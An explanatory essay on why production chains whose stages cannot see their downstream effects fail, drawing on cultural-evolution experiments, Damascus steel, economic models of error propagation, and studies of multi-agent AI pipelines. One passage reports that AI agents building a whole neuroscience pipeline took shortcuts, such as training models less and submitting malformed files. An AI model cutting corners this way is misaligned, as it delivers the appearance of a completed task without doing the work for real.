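# Coordination failures in production chains whose stages cannot see their effects on later stages

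## Production chains and what each stage cannot see

A production chain is a sequence of steps, each of which works on the output of the one before. Steel, cars, newspapers and software are all made this way. Engineers now also build chains of AI components, in which one language model writes a plan, another writes code from the plan and a third tests the code. Dividing the work lets each worker or machine specialise, but it also means that most never see what finally becomes of their work. For that reason alone, competent specialists who all want a good product can turn out a bad one. Economists, manufacturing engineers and organisation researchers have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly under different names.

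In a production chain for kitchen drawers, a sawmill dries and planes boards, a joiner cuts the boards and glues them into drawers, and a fitter installs the drawers in a customer's kitchen. Each of these steps is a *stage*, which a single worker, firm, machine or AI component carries out. The sawmill is *upstream* of the joiner (earlier in the chain) and the fitter is *downstream* (later). An *artifact* is what one stage passes to the next, such as a board, a drawer, a file, a plan or a message, and a *handoff* is the act of passing it. An *interface* is the agreed description of what an artifact must contain, what it means and what limits it must meet, such as "oak, 18 millimetres thick, no knots" for the boards. A chain whose stages are software or AI components is a *pipeline*. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts in a role within a pipeline, reading earlier work and writing messages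 or using tools.

Now suppose the sawmill takes its boards out of the kiln a day early. They are slightly damp, but they measure 18 millimetres, and the joiner's drawers slide smoothly in the workshop. Over the winter, the heated kitchen dries the wood, the wood shrinks and the joints open. The sawmill doesn't find out. This is an example of *causal opacity*, a stage's inability to observe how its output affects later stages and the final result. The sawmill does find out when a board is too thick, because the joiner sends it back the same afternoon. Opacity therefore comes in degrees and can differ between properties of the same artifact.

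The sawmill's blindness leaves two questions open. One looks ahead: if the boards stay in the kiln for another day, what will that do to the kitchens? The other looks back: this drawer has come apart, so which stage caused it? In symbols, the chain is

$$y = f_3(f_2(f_1(x))),$$

where $x$ is the raw timber, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the work of the sawmill, the joiner and the fitter, and $y$ is the state of the drawer in February. To look ahead, the sawmill has to know how $y$ would change if it altered $f_1$, and that depends on $f_2$ and $f_3$, which happen out of its sight. To look back, somebody has to start from a bad $y$ and work out which of the functions, had it been different, would have given a good one.

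Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. A sawmill owner who knows that damp boards shrink still cannot tell whether a particular drawer failed because of damp boards, weak glue or a fitter who left it in a wet garage. A repairer who traces a bad batch to the sawmill may not know how dry the boards needed to be. Tracing a failure back can also give more than one true answer, since a stronger joint might have survived the damp board. This is part of what makes *attribution*, the tracing of a result to a stage, hard.

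### Where the term comes from

The term "causal opacity" comes from research on cultural evolution, the study of how techniques and customs change as people copy one another. In that field, it means that people follow a technique without knowing why it works. The standard example is manioc, or cassava, a root that can release cyanide unless cooks process it thoroughly. *How should people approach traditions?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching essay on the work of the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich, introduces the idea with this example. Henrich argues that cooks follow the process faithfully for generations without knowing what the various steps are for. Researchers who study ritual also use the term. *Religion and Morality* describes participants who cannot explain why they perform a ceremony as they do and appeal to tradition or the ancestors.

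Mercier and Morin question the manioc story, asking whether manioc might simply taste better after the full treatment. If it does, cooks may have been responding to the taste, and the practice could have spread without blind imitation. More generally, a quick, perceptible sign that happens to accompany a distant result can guide people who cannot see the result itself, so a stage with such a sign is much less blind to its later effects than it seems.

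### The wheel experiments

In a laboratory in Lille, France, Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and colleagues tested whether a technique can improve without its users understanding it. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could be set in 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, which is smaller when the weights are close to the axle, and on the starting position of its centre of mass. Participants were divided into 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries at making the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in each chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds.

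The wheels' average speed on participants' last try rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first person in each chain to about 146 for the fifth, when the best possible speed was about 154. Each participant then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win. The average score was 4.6 out of ten for the first participants and 4.5 for the fifth. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* reports that the first participants did only slightly better than chance and that the fifth understood the wheel no better.

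In another 14 chains, people could also leave their successor a short written theory, but this did not make the wheels faster. Most theories covered one of the two physical properties or neither. People who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle did better on questions about that and worse on questions about the centre of mass, probably because they mostly built balanced wheels and so never saw how well a lopsided one could perform.

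Other researchers dispute the claim about understanding. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a similar experiment in which understanding rose along with performance. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel task again in Gothenburg with 90 people. Speeds rose as before and test scores rose only slightly, but the written theories improved up to the fourth person in the chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. That complaint is fair, but a weaker form of the Lille result still stands. People did not get better at predicting which wheel would win, though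 they may have learned something the test missed. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a field study of bow design among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, which also suggests that sophisticated tools can evolve without complete causal understanding.

Because understanding is hard to measure, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, controlled how much there was to understand. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments, again in chains of five, with 30 chains in each condition. Some participants adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that had the same payoffs as the wheel, but were not told about the wheel. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the slider settings, so that a good setting gave no hint about where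 to look for a better one.

Earnings rose along the chains in every condition, even the shuffled one, where participants could improve only by keeping settings they had found by chance. In the first experiment, participants earned about 11 pence more per try, out of a possible 40, when the sliders followed a real pattern. Part of that gain arose because people tend to start with symmetrical settings, and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. For the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom, and the gap shrank to about 4 pence. Most of it arose in the first three generations. Progress then levelled off because the most rewarding settings lay among others at which the wheel would not move. In both experiments, participants who watched the wheel roll did not earn detectably more than those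 who saw only the sliders. A rough idea of what causes what evidently helps most while there is still a lot to improve, and later progress depends more on chance discoveries.

### When somebody else sees the result

In all of these experiments, every participant saw the final result as a number after each try. Even people who had no idea why an arrangement worked could see that it did, and that was enough for them to keep it. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution* gives the general rule that copying the solution with the highest payoff gradually filters out worse ones when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but improvement slows when payoffs are noisy or late.

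In a divided version of the wheel task, four specialists would each control one weight, the wheel would roll in another building, and nobody would tell them its speed. The person in charge of the left spoke could copy a predecessor's setting but would have no grounds for preferring one position to another. Telling all four the speed would only partly help, because the speed would also depend on what the other three had changed. The sawmill cannot see the outcome of its choices, which is a more serious problem than the Lille participants' lack of an explanation, because even blind trial and error needs an outcome to select on.

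A stage that cannot see its effects on later stages can still do what it has always done, and this works well enough while the rest of the chain stays the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* likewise argues that copied techniques in general keep working while the situation is constant. But if the original materials run out, adapting the technique will often require knowing why it worked.

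People have little reason to acquire that knowledge while conditions are stable. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes a fishing game in which players left messages for their successors. In a stable world, players wrote mostly about which bait to use and didn't learn what caused what, because they didn't need to. In a changing world, more of the messages named the fish worth catching, which stayed useful when the right bait changed. Many players still passed on advice about bait, and a likely reason is that nothing had changed during their own turn. People in a craft whose supplies hold steady for longer than a working life are in much the same situation.

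### Damascus steel

Damascus steel swords, famous for a surface pattern that resembles flowing water, were made in at least two stages. Ingot makers melted steel in closed crucibles to make cakes of about 2.3 kilograms, containing about 1.5 per cent carbon, which English writers later called wootz. Smiths, often far away, forged the cakes into blades. The last blades with high-quality patterns probably date from around 1750, and smiths had stopped making even poorer ones by the early nineteenth century. Metallurgists then argued for two hundred years about how the smiths had made the blades.

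In 1998 Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, a metallurgist, a bladesmith and a retired steel executive, proposed an answer in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*. They explained the pattern as bands of tiny iron carbide particles. The bands are tens of micrometres apart and show up white against dark steel after polishing and etching. In their experiments the bands depended on traces of certain elements in the ingot, above all vanadium, of which 40 parts per million was enough. The discovery was partly luck, because their raw iron came from a Canadian ore that happened to contain vanadium. Six of the seven old blades they analysed also held at least 40 parts per million of vanadium. The seventh held almost none, but it had more than enough manganese to produce the same banding.

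From this, Verhoeven and colleagues built a hypothesis about how the craft died. To make a patterned blade, a smith had to start with an ingot from the right ore, heat-treat the phosphorus-rich ingot so it didn't crack under the hammer, and grind off the outer layer that hid the pattern. Masters could teach apprentices the heating and grinding, but nothing about the ore, because ingots with and without the right trace elements look the same. The researchers suggest that for generations all the ingots may have come from suitable ore, until the deposit ran out or smiths lost access to it. The same skilled work on ingots that looked the same would then have produced plain blades. Smiths would have stopped teaching a technique that no longer worked, and by the time good ore turned up again, nobody would have known how to use it.

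If this is right, an ingot maker could not connect a choice of ore with a pattern that appeared in a distant workshop after many rounds of heating and hammering. A smith whose blade had no pattern could not tell whether the ingot or the forging was at fault. Modern instruments made the problem only somewhat easier. Verhoeven places the discovery of the vanadium effect near the end of about ten years of experiments, in a summary that appears in Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven*, a history of the quarrel by the materials scientist Helmut Föll.

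Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, who worked on very high-carbon steels at Stanford, had a rival recipe that required no special impurities. They heated the steel almost to melting, cooled it very slowly, and then worked it at a moderate heat. Verhoeven's group tried this and got patterns that looked somewhat similar to the naked eye but quite different under the microscope. Wadsworth and Sherby replied that the group had not followed the recipe. Föll thinks their method reliably produces the carbide particles but produces the layered arrangement of the finest blades only by luck. He still sees unresolved points on both sides.

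The history is less certain than the metallurgy. Verhoeven and colleagues had no measurements from the Indian ore deposits, which they say would be the way to test their theory. It is also unclear where the steel was made. Feuerbach (2007), in *Rethinking Damascus Steel*, points out that Persia and Central Asia made crucible steel too, some of it in a ninth-century workshop at Merv in what is now Turkmenistan. There is no evidence that Damascus ever produced it, and the South Indian wootz process may not have produced the bold pattern. Feuerbach also argues that the technology was never lost, but that many Western smiths and metallurgists did not understand it.

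If the furnace and forge had been closer together, the smith and ingot maker could have talked more easily, but neither could have seen the vanadium. The exhausted mine remains an attractive conjecture. The experiments support a narrower claim, that two artifacts can pass every inspection available at the handoff and still behave differently several steps later. This claim also applies to other production chains.

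### Ignorance and conflicting interests

Nobody in Verhoeven's story cheats. The ingot makers would presumably have been glad to supply, and charge for, ingots that made better swords. The story is an example of a *coordination failure*, in which the stages of a production chain share a goal but miss it because of what they cannot see or have not agreed on. (Game theorists often use the phrase more narrowly, for players stuck in one stable pattern of behaviour when another would suit all of them better.) In a *conflict of interest*, a stage gains from something that harms the final result. A sawmill has a conflict of interest with its customers if it knows damp boards ruin drawers but ships them anyway because kiln time is expensive and the joiner will not notice.

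The loose drawer looks the same whether the sawmill doesn't know about the problem or knows and ignores it. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the sawmill would dry its boards for longer if it knew everything that happens to them in people's kitchens. If so, the problem is one of coordination; if not, the interests conflict. A fine for every loose drawer may deter a cheat, but an honest sawmill still won't know how many more days its boards need. A moisture limit written into the interface gives the honest sawmill that information, but a cheat will ignore the limit unless somebody measures the boards.

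The wheel experiments mostly kept participants' motives from affecting the results. In Lille, and again in the work of Saral and colleagues, participants earned money from the next person's results as well as their own. Gothenburg had no such payment, and motivation may have had a small effect there. The fifth people in the chains, who knew that nobody would read their theories, wrote worse ones than the fourth, and Högberg and colleagues attributed the drop to a lack of motivation. Outside the laboratory, ignorance and self-interest are much harder to separate, because opacity also makes cheating easier. For example, a joiner without a moisture meter cannot tell whether a sawmill is ignorant or dishonest.

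## How errors pass from one stage to the next

*Error propagation* occurs when an upstream error passes into the work of later stages. A good sawmill occasionally ships a bad board and a good joiner occasionally spoils a drawer, but each may do so rarely enough to look reliable when tested alone. How much harm reaches the finished kitchens depends on how many stages there are and on what the later ones do with the flawed work they receive.

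### When every stage must succeed

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake at any task can ruin the whole product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at the launch made one kind of them, seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer gives each worker a quality $q$, the share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task on average. A $q$ of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always knocks 5 per cent off its value. If the workers' mistakes are independent, the expected share of the value left after $n$ tasks is

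$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

If each stage succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a ten-stage chain succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a twenty-stage chain about 36 per cent. For a ten-stage chain to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. A manager who tests the stages one at a time and sees ten scores of 95 per cent could easily miss that about two products in five will fail.

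Because the qualities multiply, extra care at one stage is worth more when the other stages are reliable. Raising one stage from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 3.7 percentage points to the chain's success rate if the other nine stages are at 0.99, but less than 0.2 points if they are at 0.70. Kremer uses this to explain why firms put workers of similar skill together. A firm whose other workers rarely fail gains most from hiring a reliable worker, so it bids the most for one. People working at one stage cannot tell how much their extra care is worth if they don't know how reliable the other stages are.

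### Visible and hidden mistakes

The order of the stages does not affect the product unless workers can recognise a ruined item and stop working on it. In Kremer's example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. The best worker comes last because a mistake at the last stage destroys all the earlier work.

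*An Elementary Theory of Global Supply Chains* (Costinot, Vogel and Wang, 2011) extended this idea to world trade. In its model, countries differ in how often they make mistakes, and any mistake destroys the item. If a country makes mistakes at a rate $\lambda$, a share $e^{-\lambda s}$ of its items survives a stretch of stages of length $s$. When countries trade freely, those with lower $\lambda$ take the later stages. Half-finished goods cost more the further along they are, so avoiding mistakes saves more near the end. Labour is also a smaller part of the cost of late-stage goods, which favours high-wage countries, and in the model the more reliable countries have higher wages.

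The argument for putting the most careful worker last depends on people noticing mistakes straight away. Suppose a chain has two stages, each with $10 of labour, and two workers, one who succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one who succeeds 90 per cent. In either order, 89.1 per cent of items come out good. If the workers throw out ruined items at once, the average waste per item started is $1.18 with the careful worker last and $2.08 with the careful worker first. If nobody can spot a ruined item until the customer complains, the waste is $2.18 in both orders. The fault in the damp boards is hidden in this way, so the theory gives no reason to put the most careful producer at the end of their chain.

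### Errors of degree

Most flawed artifacts still have some value. A board can be slightly damp, or a plan slightly vague. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far such errors can grow in a chain of machine-learning components, and the same algebra applies to boards.

Let $x_k$ be the artifact that stage $k$ would hand over if every stage so far had worked perfectly, $\hat{x}_k$ the artifact it really hands over, and $e_k$ the distance between them. Let $f_k$ be a perfect version of the stage's work and $\hat{f}_k$ the real version. Adding and subtracting $f_k(\hat{x}_{k-1})$, which is what a perfect stage would make from the flawed input, gives

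$$e_k = |\hat{f}_k(\hat{x}_{k-1}) - f_k(x_{k-1})| \le |\hat{f}_k(\hat{x}_{k-1}) - f_k(\hat{x}_{k-1})| + |f_k(\hat{x}_{k-1}) - f_k(x_{k-1})|.$$

The stage's own error is the distance between the real and perfect versions of its work on the same input. Call the most this can be $\varepsilon_k$. The rest of the sum is the difference that the flawed input would make even to a perfect stage. If a perfect stage magnifies any difference in its input by at most a factor $L_k$, this part is at most $L_k e_{k-1}$. Therefore

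$$e_k \le \varepsilon_k + L_k e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

The table applies this to five stages that each add an error of up to 0.01.

| Largest possible error after stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 1.5$ | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| $L = 0.5$ | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

With $L = 0.5$, the total never passes 0.02, however long the chain is, but with $L = 1.5$ it reaches about 1.1 after ten stages. At the higher value, even an error of 0.0001 per stage, which few tests of a single stage would detect, could grow to about 0.66 after twenty stages. Rocha and colleagues offer this as a reason AI systems that are excellent at single steps get worse over long sequences.

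Writing out the sum for five stages shows where the final error comes from:

$$e_5 \le \varepsilon_5 + L_5\varepsilon_4 + L_5L_4\varepsilon_3 + L_5L_4L_3\varepsilon_2 + L_5L_4L_3L_2\varepsilon_1.$$

The first stage can reduce $\varepsilon_1$ by working more carefully, but how much that helps depends on $L_2$ to $L_5$, which all belong to later stages. The first stage's error of 0.01 contributes 0.051 to the total of 0.132 when $L = 1.5$, but less than 0.001 when $L = 0.5$. Under causal opacity, the sawmill doesn't know whether another day in the kiln would prevent a large error or a negligible one. The fitter doesn't have this problem, because no later stage multiplies $\varepsilon_5$.

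The $L$ values also affect where to put a careful worker when errors stay hidden. Suppose one worker can cut a stage's own error from 0.01 to 0.002. With $L = 1.5$, putting this worker at the start of the chain lowers the final limit by 0.041, compared with only 0.008 at the end. This is the opposite of the rule for visible, destructive mistakes, which puts the most careful worker at the end. With $L = 0.5$, the end is again the best place.

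These figures are upper bounds. Errors can cancel, as when a slightly thick board meets a slightly wide groove. The calculation also assumes that small differences have limited effects, but a drawer a millimetre too wide for its opening does not fit at all. When a stage has a cut-off like this, a tiny change in the input can turn a pass into a failure, and no finite $L$ describes the stage.

### Primary and propagated errors

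The terms $\varepsilon_k$ and $L_k e_{k-1}$ are separate in the inequality but usually look the same in a record of what went wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, call an error *primary* if a stage causes it itself and *propagated* if faulty input triggers it. They study self-driving cars, in which cameras and laser scanners collect data, software detects objects in it, and other software works out where the objects are. If the detector misses a car in a sharp image, the error is primary. If it misses the car because the camera delivered a noisy image, the error is propagated, and the missing car may then cause another error when the software maps the road.

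The data don't show whether a stage inherited an error or made it itself, and a bad input only makes a downstream error more likely. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of cars in clear images and 10 per cent in foggy ones. About a fifth of the misses in fog would have happened anyway, so nobody can tell from a single miss whether the fog caused it. For this reason, Pan and colleagues built a simulator in which they can damage the data between chosen modules at chosen times, for example by adding noise to camera images, and observe the effects on later modules. Finding the faulty stage is harder after a real failure, when nobody planted the error, and has its own methods.

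### Measuring how a disturbance spreads

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) uses a similar approach to estimate something close to the $L$ values in pipelines of language models. The method sends the same request through a pipeline several times. The runs differ because language models often give slightly different outputs even with their randomness turned down. For each pair of runs, the method compares the distance between the outputs of an upstream stage with the distance between the outputs of a downstream stage. How distance is measured depends on the type of output: two categories are either the same or different, two sets of documents are closer the more they overlap, and two texts are closer the more similar their meaning. The average ratio of downstream to upstream distance is the *sensitivity* of that connection. A connection is an amplifier if its sensitivity is above 1 and an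 absorber if it is below 1. A separate figure, the *occurrence-lift*, measures how much more often the downstream output changes at all when the upstream output has changed.

Nilayam and Nayak measured how changes at one stage affect later stages in two commercial chat pipelines and a public question-answering pipeline, using more than 8,200 recorded runs in total. The question-answering pipeline searches twice before it answers. Changes in its first search query were on average 3.2 times as large by the second query, but changes in the documents from the second search shrank to 0.28 times their size in the answer. In one of the chat pipelines, changes in a planning model's output grew ninefold at the stage that ranks search results, then shrank to about a third of that size in the reply, where they were still about three times as large as at the start.

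In the other chat pipeline, one stage rewords the user's request before a search. Changes in the wording nearly always altered the search results, and they grew slightly at the search step, with a sensitivity of 1.13. Only 0.37 of the change reached the final reply, because later stages reduced it. An engineer who could see only the next stage would therefore overestimate the rewording stage's effect on the reply about threefold. Multiplying the sensitivities along the path gave 0.36, close to the measured 0.37, so in this pipeline at least, the effects multiplied roughly as the $L$ values do in the inequality.

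Some small changes had large effects on later stages. The average sensitivity between the rewording and the search was 1.13, but the median was 0.65. Most changes shrank, while a minority grew a lot, in some cases because a single different word brought up different documents. When Nilayam and Nayak replaced the rewording stage's instructions, 37.5 per cent of runs took a different route through the pipeline, compared with 12.9 per cent in ordinary repeats. In some of these runs, the planner's output had changed by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the change included a category that decided which stage ran next.

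QUIVER measures change, which is not always error. Two differently worded replies can both be right, and a stage that alters its output a lot may be correcting a mistake. The distances for categories, document sets and texts are not really on a common scale, so a sensitivity just above or below 1 means little. When Nilayam and Nayak replaced the search software in the question-answering pipeline, three connections near 1 switched between amplifier and absorber, while the strong ones kept their type.

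### The same stages alone and in a chain

Researchers can measure how much errors from earlier stages harm the final result by comparing a stage's output on correct inputs with its output on the chain's real inputs. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, which covers the analysis of experiments in which scientists use light to control neurons in flies. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking the flies' bodies in video to statistically testing whether the light changed how they walked. AI agents had to write the software for either one stage at a time or the whole pipeline, and the researchers compared the results with human labels or the scientists' own software.

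The whole-pipeline test used two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones had overtaken them by December, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores. The table gives the average score on the final statistical stage over three attempts, where 1.0 is a pass.

| | Stage alone | Whole pipeline | With correct body tracking | With all earlier stages correct |
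|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

No agent ever passed body tracking, the weakest stage. Yet replacing the agents' tracking with correct data barely changed the final result, as Kremer's formula predicts, because one repair adds little while several other stages are still failing. Replacing all the earlier outputs restored most of the score. GPT-5.4's score was then within noise of its score on the final stage alone, so upstream errors could explain its whole loss. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed a little below its score on the final stage alone, which Horstmann and colleagues attribute partly to weaker code for that stage.

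Error propagation was only part of the trouble. The researchers tested three of the other stages independently of earlier stages, and the agents' software for these also got worse when they had to build the whole pipeline. For example, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.36 on tracking the flies' body parts as a separate task and 0.25 as part of the pipeline. The agents took shortcuts, such as training their models for less time, and nearly half of the model files they submitted for two of the stages broke the required format. In the inequality, $\varepsilon_k$ itself had risen. A single agent was doing seven jobs, so this part of the result need not apply to a chain of separate specialists.

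In *PCFBench*, Chen, Shu and Ren (2026) tested a system closer to a production chain. Its four agents redesign photonic crystal fibres, which guide light using a pattern of microscopic structures such as air holes. The first agent identifies the type of fibre from an image, the second estimates how much light it loses, the third explains the loss, and the fourth proposes a change to the design. Each later agent gets the earlier agents' answers. The researchers compared these runs with runs in which the agents got the correct answers instead.

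The study used three models: GPT-4o-mini (released by OpenAI in July 2024), Qwen-VL-Max (from a line Alibaba launched the same year) and Gemini-3.1-Lite (a small Google model from 2026). All three are well behind the best models of December 2026. When the agents' own answers replaced the correct ones as inputs, the share of proposals that changed the right feature of the fibre fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. The share that made a change of a sensible size in the right direction fell by 13 to 17 points. For GPT-4o-mini, that share fell from 78.5 to 65.5 per cent.

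Chen and colleagues say these errors compound along the chain, but their stage-by-stage figures do not clearly show that. For GPT-4o-mini, using predicted inputs lowered scores by 14 points at the second stage, 15 at the third, and 16 and 13 on the two measures of the final design. The scores measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable, but the drop seems to have appeared early and then stayed about level. One likely reason is that the later agents also saw images of the fibre, so they did not rely entirely on the earlier agents' text.

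When the first agent misidentified the fibre, the final agent chose the wrong direction for its change 68.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 62.5 per cent with Qwen-VL-Max. The misidentification did not cause all of these errors, since the two models also chose the wrong direction in 26.5 and 29 per cent of cases when the fibre was correctly identified. An unusual fibre may also be both harder to identify and harder to improve. About a third of the designs went in the right direction despite the misidentification, but these successes may be due to chance, because the agent was choosing only between an increase and a decrease, and a random choice would be right half the time.

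### Shared causes, shorter chains and repairs

Kremer's figure of 60 per cent holds only if mistakes at different stages are independent, and they often have a common cause. A humid summer can spoil the sawmill's boards and the joiner's glue in the same week. If each of ten stages fails on 5 per cent of items, separate tests of the stages show only that the chain succeeds between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. The rate is 95 per cent if all the stages fail on the same items, and 50 per cent if no two fail on the same item.

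Shared causes make the simple product too pessimistic, but they also make checking less effective. An inspector who catches four out of five faults reduces a 5 per cent fault rate to 1 per cent, but one with exactly the same blind spots as the worker leaves it at 5 per cent. Shared blind spots are a particular concern when one language model plays every role in a pipeline. In the fibre experiments, two experts rated designs from a single call to Gemini-3.1-Lite as good as or better than those from five arrangements of several agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra agents amplify shared biases when the underlying model lacks the relevant knowledge. This is plausible, though they measured the quality of the designs and not whether the agents made the same mistakes.

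Firms can also reorganise the chain, which the formulas treat as fixed. *Coase Meets Bellman* (Kikuchi, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) models producers who have to buy extra inputs because some items are defective. When defects are more common, each firm in the model does more of the tasks itself, so fewer firms take part and the losses compound fewer times. In the paper's numerical example, raising the extra purchases from 10 to 20 per cent of each firm's output less than doubles the price of the final good. If 50 firms instead keep equal shares of the work, the price rises about fortyfold. The firms can adjust like this because the prices they pay include the cost of defects, whereas a joiner pays nothing extra at the time for a damp board that passes inspection.

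In the model, each firm's work becomes more expensive as its share of the tasks grows. The fly study had a similar problem. When Horstmann and colleagues gave the agents only the final scientific goal, the agents merged several of the seven stages or replaced them with cruder methods, and the attempt that merged the most stages got the lowest score. Staying close to the scientists' division of the work did not guarantee success either.

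Finally, later stages can repair earlier errors. Kremer's basic formula does not allow for this, but in the inequality it corresponds to a small $L$. A joiner who measures every board and dries the damp ones again has an $L$ near zero for moisture. The absorbers that Nilayam and Nayak found may repair errors in a similar way, or they may just make little use of their input. A joiner who re-dries boards corrects only the bad ones, whereas a stage that mostly ignores its input shrinks the effect of an upstream improvement as much as that of an upstream error.

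## How improving one stage can worsen the whole

Suppose the sawmill's boards have always been half a millimetre too thick, and the joiner has set the saw to cut grooves that fit them. The sawmill then repairs its planer, and the boards come out exactly 18 millimetres thick, as the interface specifies. Correcting this error makes the kitchens worse, because the boards are now loose in their grooves and every drawer rattles. The joiner can fix this by resetting the saw in an afternoon. The harder question is whether an upstream improvement can leave the final result worse even after the later stages have adapted to it.

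### Self-defeating improvements

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one machine-learning model can worsen the system it belongs to. The paper studied systems in which some models use the outputs of others. For example, a pedestrian detector may use another model's distance estimates. Companies often train such models separately. A cloud provider may own one of them, another may need retraining every few hours, and a single upstream model may feed thousands of others.

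Let $v$ be an upstream model and $w$ a downstream one. Each has its own *test loss*, written $\ell_v$ and $\ell_w$, which measures its errors on a fixed set of test cases, so lower is better. Engineers replace $v$ with a new version $v'$ and then retrain the downstream model on the new outputs, which gives $w'$. The replacement is a *self-defeating improvement* if

$$\ell_v(v') \le \ell_v(v) \quad \text{but} \quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w)$$

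for at least one downstream model. The rattling drawers don't qualify, because they stop rattling once the joiner adapts.

To find out where the extra loss comes from, Wu and colleagues compare the trained model $w$ with three ideal ones:

- $w^*$ is the best possible model for the downstream task, with no obligation to use $v$.
- $w^\dagger$ is the best possible model that has to work from $v$'s output.
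- $w^\dagger_H$ is the best model that works from $v$'s output and belongs to $H$, the set of models the builders allow, such as all those that separate two classes with a straight line.

Let $R(m)$ be the average of $\ell_w$ over the data when model $m$ does the downstream task. The downstream risk, $R(w) - R(w^*)$, is the loss in excess of the best possible, and it splits into three parts:

$$R(w) - R(w^*) = \underbrace{R(w^\dagger) - R(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{R(w^\dagger_H) - R(w^\dagger)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(w) - R(w^\dagger_H)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

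The intermediate terms cancel, so the two sides are always equal. If the risk goes up after an upgrade, at least one of the three parts must have gone up. Some invented error rates show how this can happen:

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible model, $w^*$ | 2% | 2% |
| Best possible model using the upstream output, $w^\dagger$ | 5% | 4% |
| Best model of the permitted kind, $w^\dagger_H$ | 8% | 11% |
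| Model the engineers actually trained | 10% | 12% |

The upstream error falls from 3 points to 2, so the new output is more useful in principle. The estimation error also falls by one point. But the approximation error rises from 3 points to 7, which outweighs both improvements.

### Four ways it can happen

Improving an earlier stage can remove information that a later stage needs when the two stages' measures reward different things. Suppose an image model learns to tell cats from dogs, and an improved version does this by describing all dogs in nearly the same way. A later model that identifies dog breeds from those descriptions then lacks the details that distinguish breeds, and retraining it cannot recover them.

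The approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple to use the better input. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the upstream model predicts a position on a plane for each example, and the downstream model divides the examples into two classes with a straight line. The improved positions are more accurate, but a good boundary between the classes is now curved, so a straight line separates them less well than it did with the old positions.

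In a similar illustration, the downstream model can fit curves but is trained on only six labelled examples. After the upgrade, the right curve is more complicated and six examples are too few to find it, so the estimation error rises.

The remaining cause needs two upstream models, $u$ and $v$, that feed the same downstream model. How useful $v$ is then depends on $u$. If $v^\dagger_u$ is the best possible partner for $u$, and $w^\dagger_{u,v}$ the best downstream model for the actual pair, then part of the upstream error is the *compatibility error*,

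$$R(w^\dagger_{u,v};\, u, v) - R(w^\dagger_{u,v};\, u, v^\dagger_u),$$

where the models after the semicolon supply the input. This is the extra loss from having $v$ instead of that ideal partner. Improving $u$ can change which partner would be best and leave $v$ a worse match than before.

Suppose a fitter measures both a drawer and its opening with an old tape that reads up to 0.2 per cent long or short, depending on the temperature. On a 500-millimetre opening the error can reach a millimetre, but the drawer's measurement is off by almost the same amount, so the gap comes out right. If the fitter starts measuring drawers with an accurate laser but still uses the tape for openings, the gap can be wrong by a millimetre. The fitter cannot learn to correct for this, because the error changes from day to day.

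An upgrade can also worsen the whole by making two upstream models too alike. Suppose that of 100 faulty boards, 40 have a fault underneath and 60 have one on top. One inspector catches every fault underneath and another catches every fault on top, so together they catch all 100. Replacing the first inspector with one who catches every fault on top but none underneath raises the first inspector's count from 40 to 60, but the pair now catches only 60.

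### Detecting cars and pedestrians

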